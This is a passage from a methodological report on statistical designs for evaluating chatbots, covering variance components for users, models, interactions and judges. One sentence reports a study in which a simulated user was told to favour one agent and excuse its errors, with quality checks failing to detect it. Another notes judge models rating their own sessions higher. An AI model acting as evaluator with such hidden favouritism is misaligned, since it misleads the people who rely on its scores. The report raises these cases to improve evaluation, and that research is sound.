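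A human user would need about an hour to have two conversations with each of three models, at the pace of Seshadri and colleagues' study. If there is time for only a few repeat conversations, having each person repeat some of their pairings is enough to estimate the residual.

### Order, expectations and self-pairing

During a study, people get tired, learn to write better prompts, and judge the second chatbot against the first. If everyone met model A first, these effects would look like differences between A and the other models. Varying the order prevents this. Three models have six possible orders, so 72 people could cover all six orders of each trio in the 12-person plan. Each model would then come first for eight people, second for eight and third for eight, and would directly follow each of the other models in its trios equally often. If each person talks to every model in their trio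 twice, reversing the order in the second round (A, B, C, C, B, A) gives all three models the same average position, so fatigue that builds at a steady rate affects them equally.

Varying the order of the models spreads order effects evenly over them but leaves those effects in the residual. Including position as a fixed factor can remove the average order effect, as Kluger and colleagues show for social relations data.

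*Carry-over* is harder to handle, because it depends on what happened in the previous conversation. Someone who has already had good advice about a problem needs less from the next chatbot. Giving each person a different topic with each model helps, as long as every topic occurs equally often with every model. Gaps of several days may also help. If the outcome is emotional dependence, there may be no gap long enough, and assigning each person only one model may be the only sound option.

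Simulated users have no carry-over if every conversation starts with an empty history, but their conversations should still run in random order. If one model's conversations all run in the first week and another's in the second, and the provider updates the user simulator in between, the effect of the update will look like a difference between the models.

Participants should see neutral labels such as "Assistant 1", without logos or a recognisable layout, because someone who expects one brand to be better may be more patient with it. The same precaution applies to user simulators and judges. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, told a simulated user to favour one agent, excuse its errors and give it warmer feedback. The agents' scores and ranks shifted, but none of the three existing sets of quality checks they tried detected the favouritism.

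Researchers must also decide whether the same language model may play both the user and the chatbot in a conversation. Yan and colleagues ruled this out, which leaves some cells of the design empty. Allowing it fills those cells, but a model may do better when paired with itself because the two sides are similar. A study with several user simulators can measure this advantage by comparing a model's results when paired with itself to its results with the other simulators.

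A study with only one simulator can't make that comparison. Deng and colleagues mainly used GPT-6 Luna as the user simulator and the judge, and also tested it as a model. GPT models had the four highest average scores for meeting users' stated needs, with Luna fourth. These models may be better at meeting those needs, or they may have benefited from a simulator and judge in the same model family. Any such advantage did not extend to every measure, since Luna ranked 18th of 20 on task performance.

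### How much of the conversation to hold constant

At one extreme, every model receives the same fixed list of user messages. This reduces chance variation, but the user can't react to the model's replies. At the other extreme, the user and model converse freely from the start. The results then include all the effects of the pairing, but also more noise, because a small early difference can send two conversations in different directions.

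Intermediate designs fix the start of a conversation and let the rest vary. Zhou and colleagues begin with a real user's first message and files, then have a simulator write the user's later messages based on a profile of that user's goals, constraints and manner.

Deng and colleagues hold slightly more constant. In five of their six domains, they generate one first reply for each task, model and trial, and reuse it for every persona and for the neutral user without a persona. These conversations all start with the same opening question and the same reply. If the model used tools in that reply, they also share the resulting state. The conversations diverge from the second user message on. In the sixth domain, mathematics, the simulated student writes the opening message in character, and the model answers each student separately.

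Using the same saved reply for every persona makes comparisons between personas fairer, since no persona gets a luckier start than another. But the luck of that single reply affects the model's average, and it does not cancel out in comparisons between models. The saved reply also removes any effect of how a person first asks, which may be a large part of the user effect in practice.

Their results do not show how large that part is. Averaged over the models, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring user types was 1.6 points in mathematics, where the openings varied, and between 3.1 and 9.0 points in the other four domains with comparable task scores. But many models were close to full marks in mathematics, which left little room for users to differ. Running the same tasks with both kinds of opening would answer the question.

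A fixed script suits studies of single replies, and free conversation is better for studying how conversations affect users. A shared opening is reasonable for studying how models adapt to a user after the conversation has started.

### Refusals, early endings and missing scores

Some conversations will break off or receive no score, often because of the pairing itself. Suppose five conversations in one cell would have satisfaction scores of 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2, but the user leaves the last two before rating them. The recorded average is then 8 instead of 5.6, which hides the kind of bad pairing the study is meant to detect.

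A refusal or an early exit is usually a result, so it should receive a score. In CoMPASS, conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stopped after repeated refusals, while those with Gemini models mostly ran through the whole escalation. Discarding the short conversations would have removed most of the evidence that Haiku keeps its boundaries.

A model can also do less when the user leaves early. In Deng and colleagues' finance tasks, neutral users left after the first reply in 60% of conversations and users with personas in 7%. Conversations with personas scored 1.9 points higher, mainly because the scoring gave credit for any point the model covered at any stage. The researcher has to decide in advance whether to score the whole conversation, the average reply or only the final advice, since each treats short conversations differently. User simulators also differ in how readily they end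 a conversation. Naous and colleagues note that ordinary assistants playing the user rarely do so on their own.

Missing scores can make a comparison almost meaningless. On the programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score for meeting users' needs, 96.5 out of 100, but only 24 of its 600 planned conversations had scores. The two Gemini models averaged about 87.5 across all 600. If all of Astra's conversations had received scores, its average could have been anywhere from about 4 to nearly 100. Giving this full range is the most cautious way to report missing data, and when only a few scores are missing, the range is often narrow enough to be useful.

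Technical failures need a different rule. If a server error stops a conversation, the researcher can run it again with the same settings. If one user simulator fails most of the time, dropping it completely keeps the design balanced. Yan and colleagues dropped Gemini 3.8 Flash as a user simulator after a length limit cut off most of its visible messages.

People may also quit the study after a bad conversation and never talk to their remaining models. Reporting how many people quit after each model makes this visible.

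### A plan for 1,200 conversations

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much the risk score from 0 to 3 depends on the user, the model and the pairing. This plan uses 30 simulated users, 8 models and 5 repeats:

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Users | 10 personas × 3 user simulators; personas drawn at random from survey answers of adult chatbot users; simulators from three providers |
| Opening and instructions | The same opening request for everyone; no instruction to escalate |
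| Models | 8 chatbots drawn at random from a dated list with one per provider; fixed versions and default settings |
| Self-pairing | None of the three user simulators is among the 8 models |
| Pairing | Complete: 30 × 8 = 240 cells |
| Repeats | 5 new conversations per cell |
| Conversation | Free after the opening request; at most 10 exchanges; the user may leave earlier |
| Order | All 1,200 conversations in one random order |
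| Judging | Two judges from different providers score every conversation without seeing the model's name |
| Failures | Up to three new attempts after a technical error; refusals and early exits receive a score; the report counts both for every cell |

Each model has 150 conversations, each simulated user 40, each persona 120 and each simulator 400. These numbers are only an example. Three simulators are too few to estimate precisely how much simulators vary.

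The results would apply only to a single opening request. Adding a second request for all 30 users would double the plan to 2,400 conversations. Giving each persona its own request would add no conversations, but it would confound the effect of the user with the effect of the request.

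## Computing the user, model and interaction components

When every user talks to every model equally often, a researcher can compute the components with basic arithmetic. The example below is the same size as the plan above (30 users, 8 models and 5 repeats), but each of the 1,200 conversations has a single risk score from 0 to 100.

### Mean squares

Statisticians call the method *analysis of variance*. It uses four *mean squares*, one each for users, models, the interaction and the residual. A mean square is the variance of a set of averages, multiplied by the number of conversations in each average. For the users' mean square, the researcher averages each user's 40 conversations, computes the variance of the 30 averages and multiplies it by 40.

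The multiplication puts all four mean squares on the same scale. Suppose only chance affected the scores, and single conversations had a variance of 100. Averages of 40 conversations would then have a variance of 100/40 = 2.5, and multiplying by 40 gives 100 again. All four mean squares would be close to 100, so a much larger one suggests that something besides chance affected the scores.

For the interaction, the researcher uses what remains of each cell's average after subtracting the overall average and both main effects. The residual mean square is the variance of the five repeats within a cell, averaged over the 240 cells. Suppose the data give these values:

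| | Values compared | Conversations behind each value | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 30 averages | 40 | 29 | 1,400 |
| Models | 8 averages | 150 | 7 | 7,700 |
| Interaction | 240 remainders | 5 | 203 | 200 |
| Residual | 1,200 scores | 1 | 960 | 100 |

The researcher divides each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom. Users have 29 degrees of freedom rather than 30 because the differences between the 30 user averages and the overall average must add up to zero, so 29 of them determine the last. The interaction has 29 × 7 = 203, and the residual has four for each cell.

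### From mean squares to components

A user's average contains that user's effect, the average of eight interactions and the average of 40 residuals. The variance of these averages across users is therefore:

σ²_u + σ²_um/8 + σ²_e/40

Multiplying by 40 gives the *expected mean square*, which is the average value that the users' mean square would have over many such studies. The same reasoning gives the other three:

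residual: σ²_e

interaction: σ²_e + 5σ²_um

users: σ²_e + 5σ²_um + 40σ²_u

models: σ²_e + 5σ²_um + 150σ²_m

Purdue University's *Factorial Experiment with Random Effects*, a set of lecture notes, gives the same equations for factory parts that several operators measure. To solve them, the researcher puts the observed mean squares in place of the expected ones and subtracts whatever is not wanted:

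σ²_e = 100

σ²_um = (200 − 100)/5 = 20

σ²_u = (1,400 − 200)/40 = 30

σ²_m = (7,700 − 200)/150 = 50

The mean square for models is more than five times the mean square for users, but the model component is less than twice the user component. Much of the difference between the mean squares arises because each model's average covers 150 conversations and each user's covers only 40. The researcher therefore has to solve the equations for the components before comparing their sizes.

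| | Component | Share of total | Share without residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 30 | 15% | 30% |
| Models | 50 | 25% | 50% |
| Interaction | 20 | 10% | 20% |
| Residual | 100 | 50% | – |

The middle column divides by 200, the variance of single conversations. The last column divides by 100, the variance that cell averages would have after unlimited repeats. Both are correct, but a report has to state which one it uses, because the interaction's share is twice as large in the last column.

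### Why observed averages vary too much

The variance of the 30 user averages overstates the user component, so it can't replace the equations. That variance is 1,400/40 = 35, while the user component is 30. Of the extra 5 points, 2.5 come from the interaction (20/8) and 2.5 from chance (100/40). A user may have a high average partly because these eight models happened to suit them badly, or because their 40 conversations were unlucky.

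The same shortcut gives 51.3 for models instead of 50, and 40 for the interaction instead of 20. The interaction estimate is inflated most because averaging only five conversations per cell leaves more chance variation. The uncorrected variances give shares of 28% for users, 41% for models and 32% for the interaction. The correct shares, excluding the residual, are 30%, 50% and 20%.

The correction is larger in smaller studies. With three models and one conversation per cell, the expected variance of the user averages would be 30 + 20/3 + 100/3 = 70, more than twice the true user component of 30.

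In Kenny's six-person example, the actor effects have an observed variance of 1.772. The correction, which he describes as a forecast of the variance with infinitely many partners, subtracts the relationship variance multiplied by a weight that depends on group size. Here it subtracts 0.466, leaving 1.306, so the observed variance was 36% too high. With groups of five or four, the corrected variance is still 1.306, while the uncorrected variance changes.

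Kenny's example has only one score for each person's behaviour towards each partner, so his relationship variance also contains error. This doesn't distort the actor component, because relationship variance and error both have to be subtracted to estimate it. In the chatbot example, subtracting the interaction mean square of 200 likewise removes both interaction and chance from the user component. Repeated measurements of the same pair are needed only to separate the interaction from the residual.

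### Negative estimates

Subtracting mean squares can produce a negative variance estimate, although a variance cannot be negative. In the Purdue notes, three operators each measure 20 parts twice. The interaction mean square is 0.712 and the residual mean square is 0.992, so the estimated interaction variance is (0.712 − 0.992)/2 = −0.14.

A negative estimate is usually due to chance. If the true component is zero, the two mean squares have the same expected value, so the interaction's will be smaller about half the time. Most researchers then report zero. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) did so in *CyclicJudge*, a paper on language models as judges, when two models' scores seemed to vary less between repeated answers than judging noise alone would produce. They note that such a zero means the variability is negligible relative to the noise, not that there is none.

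Reporting the negative estimate as well as the zero helps anyone who later combines several studies. If the true interaction is zero and every study replaces its negative estimates with zero, the average across studies will be above zero.

A clearly negative estimate may be due to chance or to a wrong equation, according to Purdue University's *Experiments with Random Effects*. Suppose the five repeats in every cell cover the same five topics, and differences between topics add 150 to the variance within cells. The interaction mean square stays at 200 because every cell average includes the same topics. But the residual mean square rises to 250, so the estimated interaction becomes (200 − 250)/5 = −10. Setting this estimate to zero would hide a real interaction of 20. Adding topic to the analysis as another factor recovers it.

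### When the models are fixed

A company that wants to compare eight particular chatbots would treat models as fixed and users as random. In *The Dice Roll Method*, a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, Żatuchin (2026) argues for treating models as fixed in general because they differ systematically. This argument suits an audit of named products but is weaker for a researcher who wants to generalize to other chatbots, since users also differ systematically and are still treated as random.

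With fixed models, the model component of 50 only describes how far apart these eight chatbots are, not how much a population of chatbots varies, and the eight averages are more informative. The interaction is still a random component, because another sample of users would respond differently to the same models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats its fixed factors the same way. A fixed model's main effect is a constant, so it adds nothing to the variance, but its interactions with randomly sampled items do.

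To test for an effect, researchers divide its mean square by another mean square that would have the same expected value if the effect were absent. This ratio, called *F*, is close to 1 when there is no effect.

| Question | Mean squares | F |
|---|---|---|
| Do the eight models differ on average? | Models / interaction | 7,700 / 200 = 38.5 |
| Is there an interaction? | Interaction / residual | 200 / 100 = 2 |
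| Do users differ? (unrestricted version) | Users / interaction | 1,400 / 200 = 7 |
| Do users differ? (restricted version) | Users / residual | 1,400 / 100 = 14 |

A common mistake is to divide the models' mean square by the residual mean square. Even if the eight models were equally risky on average, the interaction would keep the models' mean square around 200, because the 30 users in the study would happen to suit some models better than others. Dividing by the residual mean square of 100 and applying the usual 5% threshold would falsely show a difference between the models about 42% of the time.

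The table has two rows for users because statisticians define the user effect in two ways when models are fixed. In the *restricted* version, a user's eight interactions must sum to zero, so the user effect is the average over these eight models, and the user component is (1,400 − 100)/40 = 32.5. The *unrestricted* version has no such constraint, and the component stays at 30. The difference of 2.5 is the interaction variance divided by eight, which the restricted version includes in the user component as real differences between users.

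Penn State's *The Two Factor Mixed Models*, a page of course notes, calls neither version wrong and says that statisticians do not fully agree on when to use each. The test for differences between the chatbot models is the same in both. The restricted version fits a company that will only ever offer these eight models, but most software for mixed models uses the unrestricted version, so a report should state which one it uses.

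### Unbalanced data

The equations above assume 40 conversations for every user and 150 for every model. If people drop out, or each person talks to only three of the nine models, simple averages are misleading, because someone who happened to talk to the three riskiest models looks like a risky user.

A *mixed model*, a statistical model with both fixed and random terms, estimates all the effects together and so takes account of who talked to whom. (The word "model" here has nothing to do with chatbots.) Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2014), in *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4*, describe a widely used package for the statistics program R. In its notation, the analysis is a single line:

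score ~ 1 + (1|user) + (1|model) + (1|user:model)

The first 1 stands for the overall average. The term (1|user) gives each user their own random deviation from it, (1|model) does the same for each model, and (1|user:model) for each cell. The residual needs no term. For fixed models, the line becomes:

score ~ model + (1|user) + (1|user:model)

The package can estimate the components by *restricted maximum likelihood*, or REML. It searches for the values that make the observed differences between scores most probable, while allowing for the averages being estimated from the same data. When the data are complete and balanced and the mean squares give no negative estimates, REML gives the same estimates as they do, here 100, 20, 30 and 50.

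REML does not allow negative components. For the 20 factory parts, it sets the interaction component to 0, and the residual falls from 0.99 to 0.88. Treating the interaction as chance variation and pooling its sum of squares with the residual's gives the same value: (27.05 + 59.50)/(38 + 60) = 0.88.

A mixed model also gives more cautious estimates for single pairings. If a cell lies 10 points above the value expected from its user and model, the best estimate of its interaction is about 5 points. Chance accounts for half the variance in these remainders (20 of 40), so the model *shrinks* each one by about half. An operator looking for dangerous pairings should rank them by their shrunken values, especially when some cells have fewer conversations.

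#### Leaving out the interaction

Researchers often write only this:

score ~ 1 + (1|user) + (1|model)

The software will run without errors or warnings. With the example data, it would report a residual of 117.5, a user component of 32.1 and a model component of 50.6. Most of the interaction has moved into the residual, and a little into the user and model components. Nothing in the output shows that pairings matter, and a reader would probably attribute the whole 117.5 to chance.

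*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) fitted a formula of this kind to 12,933 answers about 20 brands, with terms for brand, language, provider and prompt but none for their interactions. The residual was 69% of the variance. Żatuchin warns against reading it as pure noise between repeats, since it also contains every interaction. Twelve of the 15 prompts ran only once per combination of brand, language and provider, so for those prompts the data could not have separated the four-way interaction from noise even if the formula had included it.

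Adding more terms does not solve that problem. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of how language models decide on consumer complaints, used two other language models to rewrite each complaint in the style of different personas. The combination of complaint, persona and rewriting model accounted for 38.9% of the within-complaint variance in one outcome. Some personas may get different treatment for certain complaints, or some rewrites may have turned out differently by chance. The study had only one rewrite per combination, so it could not separate these explanations.

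When every reply is scored, scores can also vary within a conversation. In CoMPASS, each conversation has 5 to 12 scored replies, so Singh and colleagues included a term for the conversation. Their residual is therefore the variation between replies within a conversation. Their conversation term includes what this report calls the residual, as well as the persona-by-chatbot interaction, which has no term of its own in their model.

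#### Bayesian estimation

Bayesian estimation starts from a *prior*, a range of plausible values for each component, and updates it with the data. This produces many *draws*, each containing one possible value for every component. Computing a share in every draw gives a range of values that shows how uncertain the share is. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which applies variance components to language models' ratings, obtained intervals for its reliability coefficients this way.

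The approach is most useful when a factor has few levels or a component is close to zero. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2025) chose it for both reasons in *Interrater reliability for interdependent social network data*. Their prior ruled out negative values and, because ratings ran only from 1 to 6, standard deviations above 3. With three user simulators, however, the estimates may depend heavily on the prior, so it is worth trying several priors. A small positive estimate is weak evidence of an effect, since this kind of prior never yields exactly zero.

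Kluger and colleagues show how to use R to analyze designs with two kinds of partner, including one with a yes/no outcome, by both maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimation.

### Yes/no outcomes

Many outcomes are successes or failures. The usual choice is then a *logistic* model, which applies the two-way equation to the log odds of success. If p_ij is the probability that user i succeeds with model j:

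log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = μ + u_i + m_j + (um)_ij

There is no residual term, because the probability already determines how much single results vary by chance. To compute shares of variance, statisticians imagine a hidden continuous score behind each result, which is a success if the score passes a threshold. On this *latent scale*, the chance part of the score has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29.

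Suppose the variance components are 0.6 for users, 1.0 for models and 0.4 for the interaction. Adding 3.29 for chance gives a total of 5.29, so users account for 11% of the latent variance, models for 19% and the interaction for 8%, or 38% together. But if half of all conversations succeed, the same components explain only about 27% of the variance in successes and failures, because reducing a latent score to success or failure discards information.

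The two figures are easy to confuse because some software prints only the latent one. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, a paper on diabetes trials, warns against using the latent figure directly to plan the size of a study with yes/no outcomes. *Intracluster correlation coefficients in the Greater Mekong Subregion*, on malaria trials, says the latent scale is appropriate only if a continuous variable plausibly underlies the outcome. This is more plausible for "the user became dependent", which is a cut-off on a matter of degree, than for "the user typed the correct order number".

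*The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient* (Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth, 2017) describes a second way to define the chance variance, as 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the average success rate. This variance is 4 when half of conversations succeed and about 21 when 95% do, so the users' share in the example would be 10% in the first case and under 3% in the second. Either definition is acceptable, but shares calculated with different definitions are not comparable.

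The choice of scale can create or remove an interaction. Suppose user B's log odds of success are 1 higher than user A's with both models. If A succeeds 50% of the time with model X and 95% with model Y, B succeeds 73% and 98% of the time. There is no interaction in log odds, but in percentage points, which matter to an operator who counts failed conversations, B's advantage is 23 with X and 3 with Y.

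The average log odds also do not convert directly into an average success rate. With the components above and an average log odds of 2, a typical user with a typical model succeeds 88% of the time, but the average over all pairings is about 82%, because success rates can fall further below 88% than they can rise above it. Nakagawa and colleagues recommend simulation for an accurate conversion. The researcher draws many users and models from the fitted logistic model, computes the success rate for each pairing and splits the variance of those rates.

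*New Report*, from NIST, the US government's standards institute, applies logistic-type mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, but the sets differed in ways the averages don't show. In one set, some questions were much harder than others, and results on any given question were fairly consistent. In the other, questions differed less in difficulty, and results on the same question varied more.

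### Bounded scores

Judges usually score on a short scale, such as 0 to 3. The ordinary equation doesn't account for the scale's limits, which can produce a false interaction. Suppose risk is scored from 0 to 100, and user B would score 20 points higher than user A with every model if the scale had no upper limit. If A scores 90 with one model, B can score only 100, so the gap shrinks to 10 and the analysis shows an interaction caused by the scale.

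Scores near the end of a scale also vary less between repeats, although the equation assumes the same residual variance everywhere. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge both problems but keep the ordinary equation because it gives simple formulas. They consider it reasonable when the scale is wide compared with the spread of scores. Żatuchin's sentiment scores are far from meeting that condition, since 92% of them are exactly zero.

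An ordinal mixed model is safer for scales with a few steps. It treats the score as a hidden continuous value that several thresholds divide into those steps. *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, a talk on the statistics of language-model tests, suggests beta regression for scores such as percentages, though its basic form can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%. If the interaction disappears under a model that accounts for the limits of the scale, it was probably a ceiling or floor effect.

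### Judges as a third factor

So far, every conversation has had one score. If a single judge gives all the scores, that judge's general strictness moves every score equally and affects no component. But a judge may also be harder on some users' conversations or kinder to some models, and each of these tendencies inflates a component:

apparent user component = σ²_u + σ²_u×judge

apparent model component = σ²_m + σ²_m×judge

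apparent interaction = σ²_um + σ²_u×m×judge

The residual likewise absorbs the judge's reaction to particular transcripts and any inconsistency in scoring. More users, models or repeats do not help, because the same judge scores them all. The cure is for several judges to score the same conversations. In the running example, they might find this:

| | With one judge | Common to all judges | Specific to the judge |
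|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Models | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Interaction | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Residual | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Averaging the scores of two judges halves the last column, so the apparent model component would fall from 50 to 42.5.

Zhu and colleagues' data show how large this effect can be. In MindEval, one of their two benchmarks, five models played the therapist in ten-turn sessions with simulated patients, and the same five models scored all the sessions from 1 to 5. Applying the mean-square method to the 25 published averages gives components of about 0.50 for the therapist models, 0.13 for the judges' strictness and 0.18 for the interaction between the two. A study with only one of these judges would therefore have found, on average, a model component of about 0.68, more than a third too high. The two largest positive interactions were for models judging their own sessions,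 Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.80 points) and Qwen 2.5 (0.65 points).

Human judges have similar tendencies. Ten Hove and colleagues reanalysed conversations between 139 students, in which three raters scored how much each person mimicked the other. An earlier analysis had attributed 35% of the variance to error. When the reanalysis included raters as a factor, 8% of the variance was disagreement between raters about which people tend to mimic others, and 24% was disagreement about particular pairs, mixed with other error. The raters hardly disagreed about who tends to be mimicked. With only one rater, the 8% would have been counted in the actor component, which was 27%.

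Disagreement between judges also depends on what they score. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) had seven language models score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures. On average, differences between calls accounted for 34.4% of the variance, differences in how high each model scored overall for 33.4%, and the interaction between model and call, including noise, for 32.2%. Differences between calls accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment scores but only 13% in integrity scores. A judge that works well for one outcome may therefore work poorly for another.

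If different judges score different conversations, strictness no longer cancels out. Where it ends up depends on who scores what:

| Assignment | Component that strictness inflates |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | None |
| Each judge scores certain users | Users |
| Each judge scores certain models | Models |
| Each judge scores certain cells, assigned at random | Mainly the interaction |
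| A random judge for each conversation | Mainly the residual |

Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating judges so that each scores equally many conversations. With five judges and five repeats, each judge could score one repeat in every cell. The judges' strictness would then shift every cell average by the same amount, without extra scoring. But differences in strictness would still inflate the residual and could make the estimated interaction negative, as the five topics did. The analysis therefore needs a term for the judge even when the rotation is balanced.

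When every judge scores every conversation, the full formula is:

score ~ 1 + (1|user) + (1|model) + (1|user:model) + (1|conversation) + (1|judge) + (1|user:judge) + (1|model:judge) + (1|user:model:judge)

Each conversation needs its own label so that the conversation term contains the variation between repeat conversations, and the residual contains only variation specific to one judge's score of one transcript.

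Adding judges as a third factor makes it harder to test for differences between models by hand, because no single mean square has the right expected value to serve as the denominator. The Purdue notes give Satterthwaite's approximation. Here, the numerator would be the models' mean square, and the denominator would be the user-by-model mean square plus the model-by-judge mean square minus the three-way interaction mean square.

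The plan for 1,200 conversations uses two judges, which is too few to estimate how much judges vary in general. It is better to treat the judges as fixed and repeat the whole analysis separately with each judge's scores. If the components differ greatly between the judges, as the conclusions from CoMPASS's two judges often did, averaging their scores is not a safe way to choose a model.

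## How many users, models and repeats are needed

A researcher has to decide what to estimate before deciding how big the study should be. With the variances in the running example, the planned 1,200 conversations would be enough to rank the eight chatbots almost perfectly, but far too few to estimate how much chatbots in general differ in risk. The plausible values for that difference would span a tenfold range.

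### Estimating a variance component

A variance is hard to estimate from a few values. Eight models give eight averages, and another eight might have been much more alike or much more varied. Extra conversations with the same models make each average more precise but don't increase the number of averages.

If the effects follow a normal curve, the chi-square distribution gives the size of this uncertainty. Multiplying a mean square by a lower and an upper factor produces a 95% interval for its expected value, and the factors depend only on the degrees of freedom:

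| Levels of the factor | Degrees of freedom | Lower factor | Upper factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.32 | 13.9 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.44 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.63 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.77 | 1.35 |

With four personas, as in CoMPASS, the expected mean square could be anywhere from a third of the observed mean square to 14 times as large. With the plan's three user simulators, it could be almost 40 times as large.

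The models' mean square in the running example was 7,700, so its interval runs from about 3,370 to 31,900. Subtracting the interaction mean square of 200 and dividing by 150, as before, gives an interval of 21 to 211 for the model component. The same steps give 17 to 58 for the user component.

These two intervals ignore the uncertainty in the 200, which hardly matters here. SAS's *The VARCOMP Procedure*, a manual page for statistical software, has formulas that allow for it, and they give the same limits to the nearest point. For the interaction, the subtraction matters more, so it is better to start from a standard error. A mean square MS with d degrees of freedom has a variance of about 2MS²/d, which gives:

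standard error of σ²_um = (1/5) × √(2 × 200²/203 + 2 × 100²/960) ≈ 4.1

The estimate of 20 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is 12 to 28.

| Component | Estimate | Degrees of freedom | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 30 | 29 | 17–58 |
| Models | 50 | 7 | 21–211 |
| Interaction | 20 | 203 | 12–28 |

The interaction is the smallest of the three components but the most precisely estimated. Its upper limit is 1.4 times the estimate, compared with 1.9 times for users and 4.2 times for models. This precision comes from the 240 pairings of 30 users and 8 models, which leave 203 degrees of freedom for the interaction after the main effects. The interaction mean square has a standard error of about 10%, but half of that mean square is residual, and subtracting the residual raises the relative standard error of the component to about 20%.

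The study would also have about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant interaction if the true interaction component were only 6.

With the same eight models, even unlimited users and repeats would narrow the interval for the model variance only from 21–211 to 22–207. Spreading the same 1,200 conversations over 30 models, with 20 users and 2 repeats, would narrow it to about 30–93. The models' share of the variance, excluding the residual, is also uncertain. It was estimated at 50%, but a model variance between 21 and 211 gives a share between 30% and 81% if the user and interaction variances stay at their estimates.

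Brennan notes in *Variability of Statistics in Generalizability Theory* that Cronbach and colleagues already took this problem seriously in 1972, when there were few statistical methods for dealing with it. In *Sampling Errors of Variance Components in Small Sample Multifacet Generalizability Studies*, Smith (1978) used simulated data to show how estimates behave in small studies and to recommend more efficient designs.

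Confidence intervals are least reliable when factors such as users or models have few levels. *Confidence intervals for linear combinations of variances* (2016), a statistical tutorial, tested one method on 10,000 simulated datasets. With 10 to 15 levels per factor, the 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. With three levels per factor, coverage was further from 95% and the upper limits were often very high. The method's chi-square factors also assume a normal distribution, so one chatbot that is far riskier than the rest can make the interval too narrow.

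### Ranking the models

Ranking the eight chatbots in the study is much easier than estimating how much chatbots vary in general. The ranking depends on how precisely the study measures each chatbot's average, and more conversations make those averages more precise.

In generalizability theory, a first study estimates the variance components, and a *decision study* then uses them to calculate how reliable other designs would be. In Brennan's hypothetical example, an investigator first identifies essay prompts and raters that might be suitable, and later uses this calculation to decide how many of each to use.

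For n users and r repeats, the reliability coefficient of the models' averages is:

σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_um/n + σ²_e/(nr))

The user component is missing because every model talks to the same users, so a risky group of users raises every model's average by the same amount. A coefficient of 0.97 means that if the study were repeated with the same models and new users, the two sets of averages should correlate at about 0.97.

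| Users | Repeats | Conversations per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.83 |
| 4 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.91 |

Twenty users who each talk to every model once are better than four users who each talk to every model five times, although both plans use 20 conversations per model. Adding users reduces the error from both the user-by-model interaction and the residual, while adding repeats reduces only the residual error. With four users, the interaction term σ²_um/4 stays at 5 however often they talk to each model, so the coefficient can't exceed 50/55, or 0.91.

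The coefficient depends on the model component, which can't be estimated precisely from only eight models. With four users and five repeats, the coefficient would be 0.68 if that component were 21 and 0.95 if it were 211.

The precision of a difference between two models does not depend on the model component. With 30 users and 5 repeats, the standard error of a difference is √(2 × (20/30 + 100/150)), or about 1.6 points, so an observed difference must exceed 3.2 points to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 3.2 points, the observed difference would be significant only half the time. For an 80% chance of significance, the true difference has to be about 4.6 points.

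An operator may instead want to know whether a chatbot's average risk is below a fixed limit, such as 40 points. The choice of users then matters, because a sample of cautious users could put a risky chatbot under the limit. Variation between users adds σ²_u/n to the error variance of the average, raising it from 1.33 to 2.33 in the example.

#### A coefficient from five models

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows that collecting many scores helps little when there are few models. The study collected 60,112 scored responses from six language models on four safety benchmarks. It tested each model directly and through three *scaffolds*, programs that wrap a model and may, for example, split a question among several copies of it. Gringras then asked how reliable a single safety score for each model would be if it were averaged over all the benchmarks and scaffolds.

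One model had no usable results on one benchmark, so the calculation used the other five. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Three alternative analyses gave 0, 0.37 and 0.58. A decision study with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks predicted 0.51, but this prediction uses the same poorly estimated components.

Gringras reasonably concludes that a single composite score should not decide whether to deploy a model, but the interval is too wide for the result to be evidence that such scores are useless. The estimate is low largely because different models do well on different benchmarks, which accounted for 58.8% of the random variance. Adding benchmarks would average out these differences and raise the coefficient, but narrowing the interval mainly requires more models.

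The limits of the interval are rough. Gringras obtained them with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws five models at random from the original five, allowing duplicates, and recomputes the coefficient each time. About 96% of these draws contain at least one model more than once. *The Bootstrap and Other Procedures for Examining the Variability of Estimated Variance Components*, a report from the testing company ACT, found that the bootstrap needed several ad hoc adjustments to work reasonably well for variance components. The jackknife, which leaves out part of the data at a time, was accurate without them.

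### A ceiling that more users cannot lift

The coefficient of 0.97 applies only to the judge who gave the scores. In the earlier example with several judges, 35 of the 50 points of model variance were common to all judges and 15 were specific to one. If the ranking is supposed to hold for other judges too, those 15 points are error, and they do not shrink as users are added. With one judge and unlimited users, the coefficient approaches:

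σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_m×judge) = 35 / (35 + 15) = 0.70

The plan with 30 users and 5 repeats gives a coefficient of 0.68, already near this ceiling. A second judge scoring the same conversations would raise the coefficient to 0.80.

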